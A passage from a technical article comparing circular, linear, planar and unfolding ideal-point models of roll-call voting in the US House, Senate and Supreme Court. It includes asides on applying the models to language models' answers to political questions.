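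Yu and Rodríguez deliberately chose a prior that favours one half of the circle, because they think a straight line describes most legislatures reasonably well. Respondents confined to the top of a circle behave much like respondents on a line. The model spreads respondents more widely only if the votes support it.

The prior fits rather awkwardly with one of the model's motivations, the "horseshoe theory" that the far left and the far right are closer to each other than to the centre. Suppose the centre is at 0° and the two ends are at θ and −θ. The ends are 360° − 2θ apart around the bottom of the circle, which is less than their distance θ from the centre only if θ exceeds 120°. The prior gives any one respondent less than a 5 percent chance of being that far out. A wide spread among many respondents can loosen the prior by lowering the estimate of ω, but the prior still makes the literal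 horseshoe unlikely at the outset.

To test how much the choice of priors matters, Yu and Rodríguez refitted two Houses of Representatives with three other sets of priors. One raised the share expected in the top half to 99.5 percent, and another lowered it to 80 percent. The third kept the original prior for the ideal points but changed the one for κ, so that most prior probabilities of a yes vote were near one half instead of near zero or one. The conclusions barely changed, which is reassuring for a chamber with more than 400 members and at least 700 votes. The priors would have much more influence with a few dozen language models answering 60 questions, so an analyst should repeat the check on any such table.

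The von Mises prior also doesn't extend easily to spheres. In *A Bayesian Approach to Spherical Factor Analysis for Binary Data*, Yu and Rodriguez (2020) tried the standard generalisation, the von Mises–Fisher distribution, and found that each added dimension pushed the prior probability of a yes closer to one half. They instead gave each angle its own von Mises distribution, with concentrations of ω, 4ω, 9ω and so on, which keeps the later dimensions small unless the data require them.

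### Every item cuts the circle in half

The circular model has its own restriction, which is that the two points dividing yes from no must be directly opposite each other. At a dividing point, e = 0, so a respondent is equally far from ψ and ζ and as likely to say yes as no. A line has only one such point, the midpoint between ψ and ζ, while a circle has two, the midpoints of the short and long arcs between them. For yes at 10° and no at 50°, the dividing points are 30° and −150°.

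Every item therefore splits the circle into two halves, one where yes is the more likely answer and one where no is. Changing κ makes the transition between them sharper or gentler but can't move it.

If all respondents lie within 90° of the top, no item can make both ends more likely than not to say no while making the centre more likely than not to say yes. This is because any half-circle that contains respondents at −80° and 80° also contains everyone between them across the top. The arc joining them through the bottom is 200°, too long to fit in a half-circle. In the table's 80° row, the ends still lean towards yes on the first item, though much less firmly than the centre does. They lean towards no only beyond 90°, as in the 120° row.

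The circular model still has some advantage over a line model when all respondents are in the top half. With three respondents at −80°, 0° and 80°, and κ = 1, the chance that only the middle one says yes to the first item is 0.44 × 1 × 0.44, or about 0.20. A line model with three evenly spaced respondents can reach at most 0.15, using a flat curve at one third. If the outer two respondents are at ±120° instead, the circular model gives 0.44.

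Yu and Rodríguez report that the ideal points fell within the top half of the circle in most of their examples, including some where the circular model fitted better than the line. In those cases the improvement must come from giving votes where both ends oppose the centre somewhat better odds than a line does, added up over many votes and members, since the model can't predict such votes outright.

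### Whether a plane would do as well

Yu and Rodríguez state that adding dimensions to an ordinary model can't solve the problem of the extremes voting together. Their evidence is that the Squad still ranked among the moderates along the main dimension of a two-dimensional model. Geometrically, however, adding dimensions can solve the problem.

On a unit circle in a plane, a respondent at angle β has horizontal coordinate sin β and vertical coordinate cos β. The respondents at −80°, 0° and 80° therefore have heights of 0.17, 1 and 0.17. A plane model can put its straight cut anywhere, so a horizontal cut at a height of 0.6 can separate the middle respondent from the outer two. With a vertical discrimination of 5 and μ = −3, a normal link gives the middle respondent a yes probability of 0.98 and each outer respondent 0.02. The chance that the middle respondent says yes and the other two say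 no is then 95 percent, even though all three are in the top half of the circle. The circular model can't do this, because its cuts always pass through the circle's centre. To get similar odds, it has to move the outer respondents well past ±90°.

The two models are even closer than this suggests. A referee asked whether the distance could be replaced by 1 − cos(a − b), known as the cosine dissimilarity. Lei and Rodriguez (2023), in *Dynamic Factor Models for Binary Data in Circular Spaces*, turned the suggestion down because this quantity breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. But twice the cosine dissimilarity is the square of the straight-line distance between two points, measured through the inside of the circle. That distance does obey the rule, and the model squares its distances anyway. Using it in the utilities gives

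P(yes) = G(α₁ sin β + α₂ cos β)

which is the ordinary two-dimensional model with μ = 0 and every respondent exactly one unit from the origin. The geodesic version bends these curves slightly but has the same two restrictions.

The 2020 paper on spheres also notes that a Euclidean space with one extra dimension contains the sphere, and it tests this on simulated data with 100 respondents and 700 items. In the three simulations where the true space was a sphere, the best Euclidean model needed exactly one more dimension and reproduced the answers about as accurately as the spherical model. The spherical model still scored better on the deviance information criterion, which penalises complexity. In a fourth simulation, where the true space was Euclidean and three-dimensional, the Euclidean model scored better by a narrow margin.

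The claim is right about rankings along one axis but wrong about fit. A second dimension can account for votes in which the extremes vote together, but the ranking on the first axis stays odd because the relevant information is now on the second. For example, CNN (2019) pointed to the second dimension of DW-NOMINATE to show how far the four members of the Squad stood from their caucus, which the first dimension alone would not have shown. CNN read the second dimension as separating insiders from outsiders, or compromisers from the rest.

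The case for the circle is that it is simpler than the plane. With n respondents and m items, a line has n + 2m unknowns, a circle n + 3m and a plane 2n + 3m, so the circle has one fewer unknown per respondent than the plane. Yu and Rodríguez count 2n + 4m for the plane because they include both coordinates of both outcomes, not all of which can be determined from the votes.

| | Line | Circle | Plane |
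|---|---|---|---|
| 432 House members, 700 votes | 1,832 | 2,532 | 2,964 |
| 20 language models, 60 questions | 140 | 200 | 220 |

That saves almost nothing for a small table of language models. The circle also gives each respondent a single number, which is easier to rank than a pair of coordinates.

The circular model also gives every respondent the same intensity of disagreement. Micozzi and Saiegh describe a richer alternative, the radex, in which the angle gives the kind of disagreement and the distance from the centre gives its intensity. On a plane, a respondent who answers at random can be placed at the origin, where the discriminations have no effect, but a circle has no such point. Wherever the circular model places such a respondent, it will make firm predictions on some items and get many of them wrong.

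### Fixing the angles

Three changes leave all the probabilities in the circular model unchanged. Adding the same angle to every position rotates all the positions together, adding 360° to a single position returns it to the same point, and reversing the sign of every position swaps left and right.

Centring the prior for the ideal points on zero stops the whole solution from rotating around the circle. Mapping all angles to the range from −180° to 180° gives each position a single value, since adding a full turn doesn't change it. To rule out mirror-image solutions, the analyst fixes the sign of a respondent with known politics, such as a party whip. Lei and Rodriguez needed three justices for this, because no Supreme Court justice served throughout the period they studied. They kept William Douglas negative until 1966, Thurgood Marshall negative until 1990 and Clarence Thomas positive after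 that.

The prior only weakly determines which point on the circle counts as the top, especially when the circular shape is most pronounced. If the respondents are spread almost evenly around the circle, the estimated ω is close to zero, the prior is nearly flat, and the data provide little information about where the top should be.

Stretching the positions on a circle, unlike on a line, changes the probabilities. For example, doubling the angles of two respondents at 60° and −60° moves them to 120° and −120°, which are still 120° apart. Because the circle has a fixed size, the model can estimate κ alongside the positions, and an analyst can compare the spread of ideal points across data sets.

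### When the circle becomes a line

If all the positions are close together at the top of the circle, its curve hardly matters. Distances around the circle are then ordinary differences between positions, and the beta link is close to a normal link if κ is large.

In the line example, yes was at 0.375, no was at −0.375, and respondents at −1, 0 and 1 had yes probabilities of 0.07, 0.50 and 0.93. Halving all these positions and reading them as radians puts the outer respondents at about ±29°. With κ = 779, the circular model then gives the same three probabilities.

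So does a very different item, with yes at 90°, no at −90° and κ of about 10.6. The two response functions differ noticeably only near the bottom of the circle. If no respondent is there, an analyst can't tell from the answers which version is right. As on a line, many pairs of outcome positions then fit almost equally well, so the analyst shouldn't read much into a single item's κ or estimated positions.

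Yu and Rodríguez describe the line model as the limit when ω and κ grow in proportion. This is correct for items whose outcomes stay far apart, such as the second item. If the outcomes bunch together along with the respondents, κ has to grow with the square of ω, because squared distances shrink faster than distances.

### Turning a circle into a ranking

A circle has no first or last place, so to rank respondents, Yu and Rodríguez cut it at the bottom and unroll it, ordering them from −180° to 180°. They justify this by projecting the circle onto a line that touches it at the top, which places a respondent at angle β at tan β. Because tan β increases throughout the range from −90° to 90°, the projection and the unrolled circle give the same order if everyone is in the top half.

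The ranking is unreliable near the cut. Respondents at 175° and −175° are only 10° apart and will answer most items alike, yet one ranks first and the other last. A tiny change in the data could move either one across the cut to the other end of the ranking. Ordinary averages can also mislead. If a respondent's posterior draws are evenly split between 179° and −179°, their ordinary mean is 0°, on the opposite side of the circle from every draw. Averaging the draws as directions avoids this error, but no average can put positions on a circle in a natural order.

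Lei and Rodriguez interpret the justices' ideal points according to how far they spread around the circle. If all the points lie within a half-circle, Lei and Rodriguez rank the justices. If the points spread wider but none is near the bottom of the circle (±180°), they group the justices into two or sometimes three clusters and still speak of liberal and conservative blocs. If a justice is near the bottom, they don't apply either label to that justice. They regard this as a strength of the model, since it can represent a justice who fits neither camp.

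The ranking is most secure when all respondents are within 90° of the top of the circle, but in that region no item can make both ends more likely than not to oppose the centre. The model can predict that both ends will oppose the centre only if it places some respondents in the lower half, where the ranking is less secure.

### Measuring how spread out the respondents are

Yu and Rodríguez summarise the spread with the circular variance:

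χ₀ = 1 − √(C² + S²)

where C is the average of cos β over all respondents and S is the average of sin β. Picture each respondent as an arrow of length one. The square root is the length of the average arrow. If all arrows point the same way, χ₀ is 0, and if they cancel out completely, it is 1.

They use χ₀ to measure how circular a legislature's voting is. A small value shows that the respondents are bunched together and that a line would probably be adequate. A large value is harder to interpret. Two equal parties placed at ±30° have a circular variance of 0.13, and at ±80° they have 0.83, although in both cases everyone is in the top half of the circle. The variance reaches 1 at ±90°, then falls to 0.50 at ±120° because the parties are now closer together around the bottom. The measure therefore rises with ordinary two-party separation and can fall just as the ends of the spectrum start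 to meet. It is better to report it with the share of respondents beyond 90°.

### Drawing samples on a circle

Samplers for line models rely on regressions with normal errors, which the beta link and the geodesic distance rule out. Treating β as an ordinary number between −180° and 180° would also create an artificial boundary at the bottom of the circle. Yu and Rodríguez avoid both problems by using the method from *Geodesic Monte Carlo on Embedded Manifolds* (Byrne and Girolami, 2013), which works with points on the circle instead of angles. The method updates one respondent as follows.

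1. Write the current angle as a point in the plane, x = (cos β, sin β).
2. Draw a random push φ from a two-dimensional normal distribution, and remove the part of it that points off the circle. What remains points along the circle, clockwise or anticlockwise.
3. Adjust the push by half a step in the direction in which the posterior probability increases, and again remove any part that points off the circle.
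4. Slide the point around the circle for a short time ε at the speed ν set by the push. The new point is x cos(νε) + (φ/ν) sin(νε), which simply turns the angle by νε, and the push turns with it.
5. Adjust the push by another half step, as in step 3, then repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times.
6. Compare the end of the path with the start. Accept the new angle with probability 1 if the posterior density times exp(−|φ|²/2) has gone up, and otherwise with probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old.

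The posterior's slope guides the path, so the sampler can move far without landing on implausible values. The last step corrects the small errors from moving in finite increments. The same procedure updates ψ and ζ, while simpler random proposals are enough for ω and κ.

Yu and Rodríguez randomly varied the number of repetitions between 1 and 10 and the step size within a narrow range, aiming to accept 60 to 90 percent of proposals. They discarded the first 20,000 to 80,000 rounds, depending on the data set, and kept 20,000. They also compared several independent runs to check that all had settled on the same answer.

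That check matters because circular posteriors can have more than one peak. Suppose ω = 3 and a language model has answered only three items, all like the first one in the table, with κ = 1. It said no to all three and refused the partisan questions. The posterior density is proportional to |β|³ exp(3 cos β), which is highest at about 64° on either side of 0°. The answers show that the model dissents from the centre, but not in which direction. Its average position would be 0°, where the density is zero. Reporting that average would wrongly place the model at the centre, so the analyst needs to look at the whole posterior.

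When peaks are far apart, the sampler may also stay on one of them for the entire run. Byrne and Girolami saw this in one of their tests and fixed it by running ten chains at once, most of them on flattened versions of the target that are easier to cross, and letting neighbouring chains swap positions.

### A prior with two peaks

Members of a two-party legislature tend to cluster around two positions, but a von Mises distribution has only one peak. A von Mises prior centred on zero therefore puts most of its probability in the gap between the parties. Hundreds of votes will easily outweigh this prior, but a language model's answers to only ten questions might not, and the model's estimated position would then be pulled into the gap.

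Lei and Rodriguez replaced the von Mises prior for ideal points with a projected normal distribution, which draws a point from a two-dimensional normal distribution and keeps only its direction from the origin. If the normal distribution is centred well above the origin, most directions are close to 0° and the result looks much like a von Mises distribution. If it is centred on the origin and its horizontal variance is four times its vertical variance, directions of ±90° are four times as likely as 0° or 180°, so the prior has peaks at 90° and −90°.

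Before seeing any votes, they still chose settings that favoured a single peak in the top half. For the Supreme Court, the fitted distribution had two peaks anyway.

The change also simplifies the sampling, because each angle now comes from a pair of normal variables and Lei and Rodriguez can use an elliptical slice sampler. It draws a second set of values from the prior and mixes it with the current set, in proportions given by the sine and cosine of a random angle. If the likelihood of the votes under the mixture exceeds a random threshold, the sampler accepts the mixture. Otherwise, it narrows the range of mixing angles and tries again, so there is no step size to tune. The normal variables also allow each justice's position to drift gradually from one term to the next. An analyst could track successive versions of a language model in the same way, provided that the questions didn't change.

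## What circular models found in legislatures and courts

Yu and Rodríguez fitted a line and a circle to the votes of 432 members of the House of Representatives in 700 roll calls from 2019. They then ranked the members, starting with the most liberal at 1. Replacing the line with a circle moved the four members of the Squad by more than 160 places, while adding a second dimension to the line moved them by at most 16. The ranges in brackets have a 95 percent posterior probability.

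| Member | Rank on a line | Rank on a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Ayanna Pressley | 172 (131–196) | 5 (1–21) |
| Ilhan Omar | 176 (135–198) | 2 (1–8) |
| Rashida Tlaib | 180 (146–200) | 2 (1–9) |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 203 (185–215) | 3 (1–11) |
| Justin Amash | 249 (244–255) | 432 (432–432) |
| Matt Gaetz | 314 (297–332) | 418 (412–423) |
| Thomas Massie | 356 (334–375) | 431 (430–431) |

The data include about 234 Democrats, so a rank of 203 places Ocasio-Cortez among the party's more conservative members. Most Republicans kept similar ranks on the circle, but Amash, Gaetz and Massie are the main exceptions.

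When the four Democrats first broke with their party, Lewis expected their NOMINATE scores to move back to the left as the House voted on other things, but the updated scores for 2019–20 still place them 17th, 29th, 33rd and 34th most liberal among 58 first-term Democrats. Lewis lists only 13 votes in those two years on which all four voted together and NOMINATE gave them, on average, less than a 40 percent chance of voting as they did.

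Yu and Rodríguez also tried a clustering method that groups members who vote alike, without assuming that their positions lie on a line or a circle. It divided the Democrats into 18 members from the most vulnerable seats, 61 mostly newer members, and 155 others, including the party leadership and the Squad. The Squad's place in the largest group is a reason to doubt that they are moderates, but it doesn't show that they are on the party's left edge.

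### A vote that joins both ends

House resolution HRES246 opposed the movement to boycott Israel, called for direct negotiations, supported a two-state solution and reaffirmed Americans' right to protest. Sixteen Democrats voted no, including three members of the Squad, as did one Republican, Massie.

The Democrats' main motive was support for the Palestinians. Tlaib spoke of her Palestinian grandmother and objected that the resolution targeted political speech. Massie objected to telling Israel to accept a two-state solution and thought Congress should not condemn private boycotts. Both sides were concerned about free speech but wanted very different things for Israel.

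The circular model places this vote's "no" position roughly opposite the average member and its "yes" position close to the average supporter, so the probability of a yes falls towards both ends. Such a curve is hardly necessary to explain this vote, because a line that put the sixteen Democrats on the far left would mispredict only Massie. The evidence for the circle has to come from many such votes combined.

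Amash is doubtful evidence for the circle. He was a founding member of the hard-line conservative Freedom Caucus, so placing him between the parties looks wrong. But in 2019 he left the Republican party, supported the impeachment of Donald Trump and co-sponsored Pressley's bill to abolish the federal death penalty, so ranking him as the most conservative member of the House that year also seems odd. Yu and Rodríguez concede that libertarians such as Amash and Massie, who are conservative on economics and liberal on social issues, make a good intuitive case for a plane. They consider Gaetz, who is not a libertarian, better evidence for the circle.

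### How well the circle fits the House

Yu and Rodríguez used WAIC to compare linear and circular models in every House from the 100th to the 116th. WAIC takes the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the votes and subtracts a penalty for the model's flexibility. In their table, higher values are better, which means closer to zero because logarithms of probabilities are negative.

| House | Line | Circle | Better fit |
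|---|---|---|---|
| 100th (1987–88) | −94,801 | −98,634 | line by 3,833 |
| 107th (2001–02) | −71,230 | −70,242 | circle by 988 |
| 111th (2009–10) | −74,435 | −74,976 | line by 541 |
| 112th (2011–12) | −120,633 | −120,313 | circle by 320 |
| 113th (2013–14) | −75,718 | −75,249 | circle by 469 |
| 114th (2015–16) | −68,118 | −67,198 | circle by 920 |
| 115th (2017–18) | −56,104 | −54,994 | circle by 1,110 |
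| 116th (2019 only) | −33,131 | −31,403 | circle by 1,728 |

The line fits better in ten of the twelve Houses before the 112th, and the circle fits better in all five from the 112th on. Yu and Rodríguez see a fundamental change in American politics around 2010 and call the circle's earlier leads modest. But its lead in the 107th House was larger than its lead in the 112th, 113th or 114th. The steady growth of the circle's lead after 2010 is more convincing than a sudden break.

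A gap of 1,728 points is also small for a table of roughly 300,000 individual votes, as in 2019. If the values are plain log scores, as their negative signs suggest, the circular model raises the typical probability of the vote a member cast from about 89.6 to 90.1 percent. Even with so small a change, a few members' positions can shift greatly, because they depend on a handful of unusual votes.

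The linear model's better fit in the earlier Houses is harder to explain. The circular model can closely approximate a line, and it has only one extra unknown per item, or 939 in the 100th House. An unnecessary unknown usually worsens the score by about a point or less, so most of the 3,833-point gap probably comes from something else, perhaps the priors or the link function. Yu and Rodríguez tested other priors only on the 112th and 116th Houses, where the circular model fits better.

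These comparisons also test the circle only against the one-dimensional line. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2023) presents an unfolding model that outperforms the line in every House from 1987 to 2022, including those where the line outperforms the circle.

### Republicans after 2010

The circular variance, which measures how widely members spread around the circle, was highest from the 112th House onwards. It mostly fell among Democrats over the three decades but rose among Republicans, most sharply after the 2010 election brought in candidates backed by the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement.

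Yu and Rodríguez take the measure's overall rise as a sign that the extremes were voting together more often, but ordinary separation between the parties also raises it. The measure jumped in 1995, when the Republicans took control of the House, even though a line fitted that House better than a circle by 2,970 points.

The individual rankings are more informative. In the 112th House, the circular model moves Dennis Kucinich, a very left-wing Democrat, from 76th to 2nd most liberal. The 15 Republicans whose ranks change most all move in the conservative direction. Twelve of them belonged at some point to the Tea Party Caucus, the Liberty Caucus or the Freedom Caucus. If a third of House Republicans had belonged to one of these groups, a random 15 would include about five who had.

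Kucinich and Amash were two of the four members who voted against a bill to set up a border security task force. As with HRES246, the circular model puts the "no" position on the opposite side of the circle from most members.

### The Supreme Court

Lei and Rodriguez fitted their circular model to the Supreme Court's non-unanimous decisions from 1937 to 2021. They compared it with the Martin–Quinn scores, the best-known estimates of justices' positions on a line, which also allow a justice's position to change from term to term.

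The circle fits better in most Supreme Court terms. The main exceptions are the years under Chief Justice Warren Burger (1969–86) and the first few terms under William Rehnquist. The Court study's formula multiplies WAIC by −2, so lower values are better, the reverse of the other study's scale. One sentence in the Court paper contradicts this formula by describing the circular model's scores as "higher" while arguing that the model fits better.

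A circular model often fits votes better than a line without much changing how the voters are ranked. Since the early 1970s the justices have stayed within about half the circle, in two clusters, and both models rank them in much the same order. The circle's advantage in recent decades comes from cases in which justices at both ends vote together against those in the middle. In one such case from the 2001 term, the line model put the positions for affirming and reversing the lower court in almost the same place, so the justices' ideal points explained nothing about how they voted. The circular model kept those positions well apart and rotated them about 90° from their places in a typical partisan case.

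The ranking changes much more around 1950. Felix Frankfurter had helped found the American Civil Liberties Union, but as a justice he became the Court's leading advocate of judicial restraint, the view that judges should rarely overrule legislatures and governments. Many historians describe him as the eventual leader of the Court's conservative wing. The Martin–Quinn scores make him the median justice in the 1953 term. In the scores for 1949–52, the justices closest to William Douglas and Hugo Black are Frankfurter and his ally Robert Jackson, who often clashed with them.

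For 1948–50, the circular model places the justices in three groups about 120° apart: President Truman's appointees and Stanley Reed, Douglas and Black, and Frankfurter and Jackson. This arrangement allows any one group to oppose the other two, depending on the case. On a line, one group has to be in the middle, and no monotone response function can make that group likely to vote alone against the other two.

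This explains why the circle fits those terms so much better, but it puts Frankfurter in a third camp rather than among the conservatives. A planar model could also separate any one of three groups from the others, but Lei and Rodriguez didn't fit one. Their history of the period suggests that the plane's second dimension might be judicial restraint. Liberals had favoured restraint when a conservative Court was striking down Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws. Once Roosevelt's appointees controlled the Court, several of them dropped the principle or applied it selectively, while Frankfurter kept to it.

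Black also changes. On the line, he starts as a liberal and gradually becomes a centrist. On the circle, he stays mostly near the bottom, where rankings are unreliable, and his position shifts dramatically between 1968 and 1969. Lei and Rodriguez connect this with the historian Noah Feldman's description of Black as "now liberal, now conservative" late in his career, but that could describe a centrist on a line equally well. The shift also coincides with the arrival of a new chief justice, and Lei and Rodriguez warn that changes in the cases the Court chooses to hear can look like changes in the justices.

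### Two senates

The House and Court studies don't show whether a plane would have fit the votes as well as a circle. Yu and Rodriguez come closer to answering this in their study of the US Senate, where they use the deviance information criterion to compare spheres and Euclidean spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

For the Senate of 1991–92, a three-dimensional Euclidean space fits best. The circle and the line give almost the same ranking, but the line fits better. For the Senate of 2017–18, the surface of a sphere fits best, with the circle a close second. Both fit better than the planes and higher-dimensional Euclidean spaces that Yu and Rodriguez tried. This result is the strongest evidence in these studies that a curved space can do more than substitute for a missing dimension, although it comes from a single Senate.

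The five senators whose ranks differ most in 2017–18 are Rand Paul, Mike Lee, Jeff Flake, Bob Corker and John Neely Kennedy. Yu and Rodriguez describe all five as hard-line conservatives who sometimes vote with left-wing Democrats. That description fits Paul and Lee well, but Corker was better known as a deal-maker, so it is less clear that his change in rank is a correction.

Luque and Sosa noted in 2022 that spherical voting models were not yet widely used. Abel Rodriguez is an author of all the studies of the House, the Senate and the Court. *Parapolitics and Roll-Call Voting in Colombia* (2025), by a different team, Sosa, Luque and Valero, applies the circular model to 136 votes in the Colombian Senate of 2006–10. Both the circle and the line mainly separate the governing coalition from everyone else, including opposition, independent and minority-party senators, and neither produces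 a conventional left-right order.

Sosa and colleagues also used the positions to predict which senators were implicated in a scandal over links with paramilitary groups. Each one-unit move towards the coalition raised the log-odds of involvement by 0.52 on the line and 0.53 on the circle. They conclude that geometric assumptions matter and that the circle is more flexible, but their main political finding is the same with both models, and they don't report a WAIC or similar comparison.

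After they excluded three senators with extreme values, their two sets of positions correlated at 0.824. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from how they converted the circle to a line. They measured each senator's angle from one coalition senator and took its tangent, which is 1 at 45°, 5.7 at 80° and 57 at 89°. This greatly stretches the positions of senators far from the coalition, and the largest discrepancies were among the more extreme members of the opposition. Comparing the angles themselves would have been a fairer test.

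### Who counts as extreme

Much of the case for the circular model is that its rankings look right to people who follow politics. That is good evidence only if their judgement is independent of both the votes and the choice of model, and for the Squad it isn't fully independent. Yu and Rodríguez begin their paper with the linear model's strange ranking of the four, cite Lewis's posts about it, and then present a model that removes the anomaly. Because the model had to rank the Squad correctly, its success there is weak evidence that it will rank anyone else correctly.

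The Republicans of 2011–12 are a better test, because joining a caucus isn't a roll-call vote. But politicians who often defy their leaders may be more likely to join a rebel caucus, so membership partly reflects the same behaviour as the votes. Historians' views of Frankfurter have a similar weakness, because they draw on the decisions that the model uses as well as on letters and biographies.

Some of the supporting details come from outside the votes. Gaetz wore a gas mask on the House floor in March 2020, after the period analysed, apparently to mock a coronavirus spending bill. But anecdotes like this are easy to find once a model has classified a politician as extreme. In a fairer test, researchers would fix the list of extremists before fitting the model.

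Position estimates based on other kinds of data could supply such a list. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) reviews estimates from campaign donations, candidates' platforms and social media posts. These all separate Democrats from Republicans, so they correlate very highly overall, but they agree only weakly within each party. The circle's corrections are mostly within parties, so a high overall correlation would be little evidence of whether they are right. The weak agreement also means no single source can settle who is extreme. The paper combines several sources into a consensus score, and a version of that score without roll-call votes could show whether the circle or the line ranks members of the same party more accurately.

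When a referee asked whether the circle ever makes a moderate look extreme, Yu and Rodríguez gave John Campbell, a California Republican, as a counterexample. He is one of the 15 members who moved most in the 112th House, and most analysts wouldn't call him a firebrand. He opposed a defence bill because it allowed the military to detain American citizens indefinitely, which put him on the same side as some very liberal Democrats. Yu and Rodríguez also mention his vote to let gay people serve openly in the military, but he cast it in December 2010, before the 112th House met, so it can't have affected this ranking.

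Campbell's case shows how a circular model can misplace a member. A linear model moves members towards the center when they vote with the other party. A circular model does the same when they join the other party's centrists, but moves them outwards when they join its extremists. This is right for a member who rejects a bill because it doesn't go far enough, but it may be wrong for a fairly mainstream Republican who cares about civil liberties, and votes alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

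Some colleagues objected that the horseshoe theory of the far left and far right makes little sense as an account of the House. Yu and Rodríguez reply that this objection is deductive, and that they prefer to use the data to assess how much support the theory has. They think a circular space is worth fitting as long as it is minimally plausible. They accept that other explanations are possible, such as occasional large random shocks to members' choices, or response functions that rise and then fall.

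That is a good reason to fit the model, but a better fit than a straight line only weakly supports the theory. Horseshoe shapes can also appear when a method represents complicated preferences in too few dimensions, as Lee and colleagues warn about models based on ordinary distances. And voting against the same resolution doesn't mean Tlaib and Massie have similar politics overall.

The fitted positions don't form a literal horseshoe in most cases either, because they stay in the top half of the circle.

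## Other explanations for opposite ends agreeing

In February 2019 the House of Representatives voted 300 to 128 for a spending bill that avoided another government shutdown. Conservative Republicans voted no because the bill didn't fund the border wall that Donald Trump wanted. Some left-wing Democrats, including the Squad, voted no because it did too little to reduce the number of beds in immigration detention centres. The two groups may still be far apart, with the bill between them and too far from both, whereas a circular model explains such a vote by moving them closer together.

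### A no from either side

Psychologists call models based on this second idea unfolding models. Support for a proposal is highest among respondents whose position matches it and falls with distance in either direction, so respondents can say no for opposite reasons. In *Ends Against the Middle*, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery applied one such model, the generalized graded unfolding model (graded model for short), to roll-call votes. Psychologists published it in 2000 for use with questionnaires.

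One example is a 2014 Supreme Court case about a man convicted of possessing child abuse images. A victim wanted him to pay for all the harm she had suffered, although many other people also had the images. The majority held that he should pay a share. Sonia Sotomayor dissented because she thought he should pay for everything, while John Roberts, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented because they thought he should pay nothing. Since the recorded vote had only two options, all four were recorded as voting the same way. In about a quarter of the non-unanimous cases from 2010 to 2016, the most extreme justices on both sides voted together.

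The idea fits Congress less obviously, because a member choosing between a bill and the status quo should support any bill that brings policy closer to their own position. The line model follows from that choice. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery reply that members at the extremes sometimes refuse to support such bills, perhaps to show voters where they stand or to hold out for a better offer.

The graded model splits each answer into two hidden ones, such as a no from the left and a no from the right, and adds their probabilities. For a yes/no item the formula simplifies to

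P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αw) [e^(α(β − δ)) + e^(−α(β − δ)) − 1])

where β is the respondent's ideal point, δ is the proposal's position, α is the discrimination and w is roughly the distance at which support falls to one half. With α = 2 and w = 2, the probability of a yes is 0.98 at the proposal's own position, 0.89 one unit away, 0.50 at two units and 0.12 at three, in either direction.

If all the respondents are on one side of the proposal, they cover only half of the hump, so the curve only rises or only falls. The graded model therefore works almost as well as the ordinary line model when the line model is right. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated 100 respondents who answered 400 items exactly as the line model assumes, and the two models' estimated positions correlated at 0.997.

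To test whether the peaked curves merely pick up a second dimension, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated votes with two true dimensions. The graded model's positions still correlated at 0.99 with NOMINATE's first dimension, so a second dimension doesn't by itself disturb the ranking. They concede that exceptions are possible. A likely one is a dimension on which both ends score alike, such as hostility to party leaders. If both ends opposed bills because the leadership wrote them, a two-dimensional model and a peaked curve might describe the votes about equally well, and only the members' stated reasons could show which explanation was right. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery found virtually no hidden agreement on policy in the votes they examined, although the Israel boycott resolution, where both sides worried about free speech, is a partial exception.

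The graded model improves the overall fit only slightly. It correctly classified 95.3 percent of House votes from early 2019, compared with 95.2 percent for NOMINATE with either one or two dimensions. The gain is larger among members at the extremes. On final passage votes, the graded model correctly classified 95.5 percent of the Squad's votes, compared with 88.8 percent for both versions of NOMINATE.

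### One yes between two noes

The graded model requires symmetric curves and has no clear link to the theory of choice behind the line model. Lei and Rodriguez start from that theory and give each item three positions instead of two. The yes position, ψ, lies between two no positions, ζ₁ and ζ₂. One no position can be the status quo, and the other a more radical policy that some legislators would prefer to the bill. As in the line model, each option loses value with the square of its distance from the respondent, and its value includes a random disturbance. The respondent says yes only if the yes option has a higher value than both no options.

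The simplest formula comes from Lei and Rodriguez (2024), in *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data*, who use the disturbances that produce a logistic curve:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α₁(β − δ₁)) + e^(−α₂(β − δ₂)))

Here α₁ = 2(ψ − ζ₁) and α₂ = 2(ψ − ζ₂), while δ₁ and δ₂ are the midpoints between the yes position and each no position. Because α₁ and α₂ have opposite signs, one exponential shrinks and the other grows as the respondent moves right. In the next table, the yes position is at 0 and the right-hand no position is progressively farther away.

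| Respondent | Noes at −2 and 2 | Noes at −2 and 4 | No at −2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last column is an ordinary line model, because the second exponential disappears as ζ₂ goes to infinity, leaving the standard logistic formula. The same data set can therefore contain partisan items with rising or falling curves and compromise items with peaked ones.

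In their main version, the probit unfolding model, Lei and Rodriguez use normal disturbances. The probability of a yes is then the chance that two normal variables both fall below their limits, α₁(β − δ₁) and α₂(β − δ₂). The variables each have a variance of 2 and correlate at one half, because both comparisons involve the disturbance to the yes option. When one no goes to infinity, the result is the usual normal curve evaluated at α₁(β − δ₁)/√2. (The published limit omits the √2, which affects only the scale.)

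This model can handle votes that the circular model can't. In the table's first column, both ends will almost certainly reject a proposal that the centre supports. The circular model can make that outcome likely only by moving the ends past the sides of the circle.

But the unfolding model requires the yes position to be in the middle, so it can't describe an item that both ends support and the centre rejects unless the analyst reverses the coding. This matters for the Supreme Court, where Lei and Rodriguez code a vote to reverse the lower court as a yes. Their curves can represent cases where only the centre votes to reverse, but not cases where only the centre votes to affirm. A circular model can represent both by swapping the yes and no positions.

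In the probit unfolding model, the positions of one yes and two noes would determine α₁, α₂, δ₁ and δ₂, but Lei and Rodriguez estimate all four separately because this improves the fit. The fitted curves therefore no longer correspond exactly to a yes between two noes. For 20 language models and 60 questions, the unfolding model has 260 unknowns, 40 more than even a model that places the language models on a plane.

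### Does a peaked line fit better than a circle?

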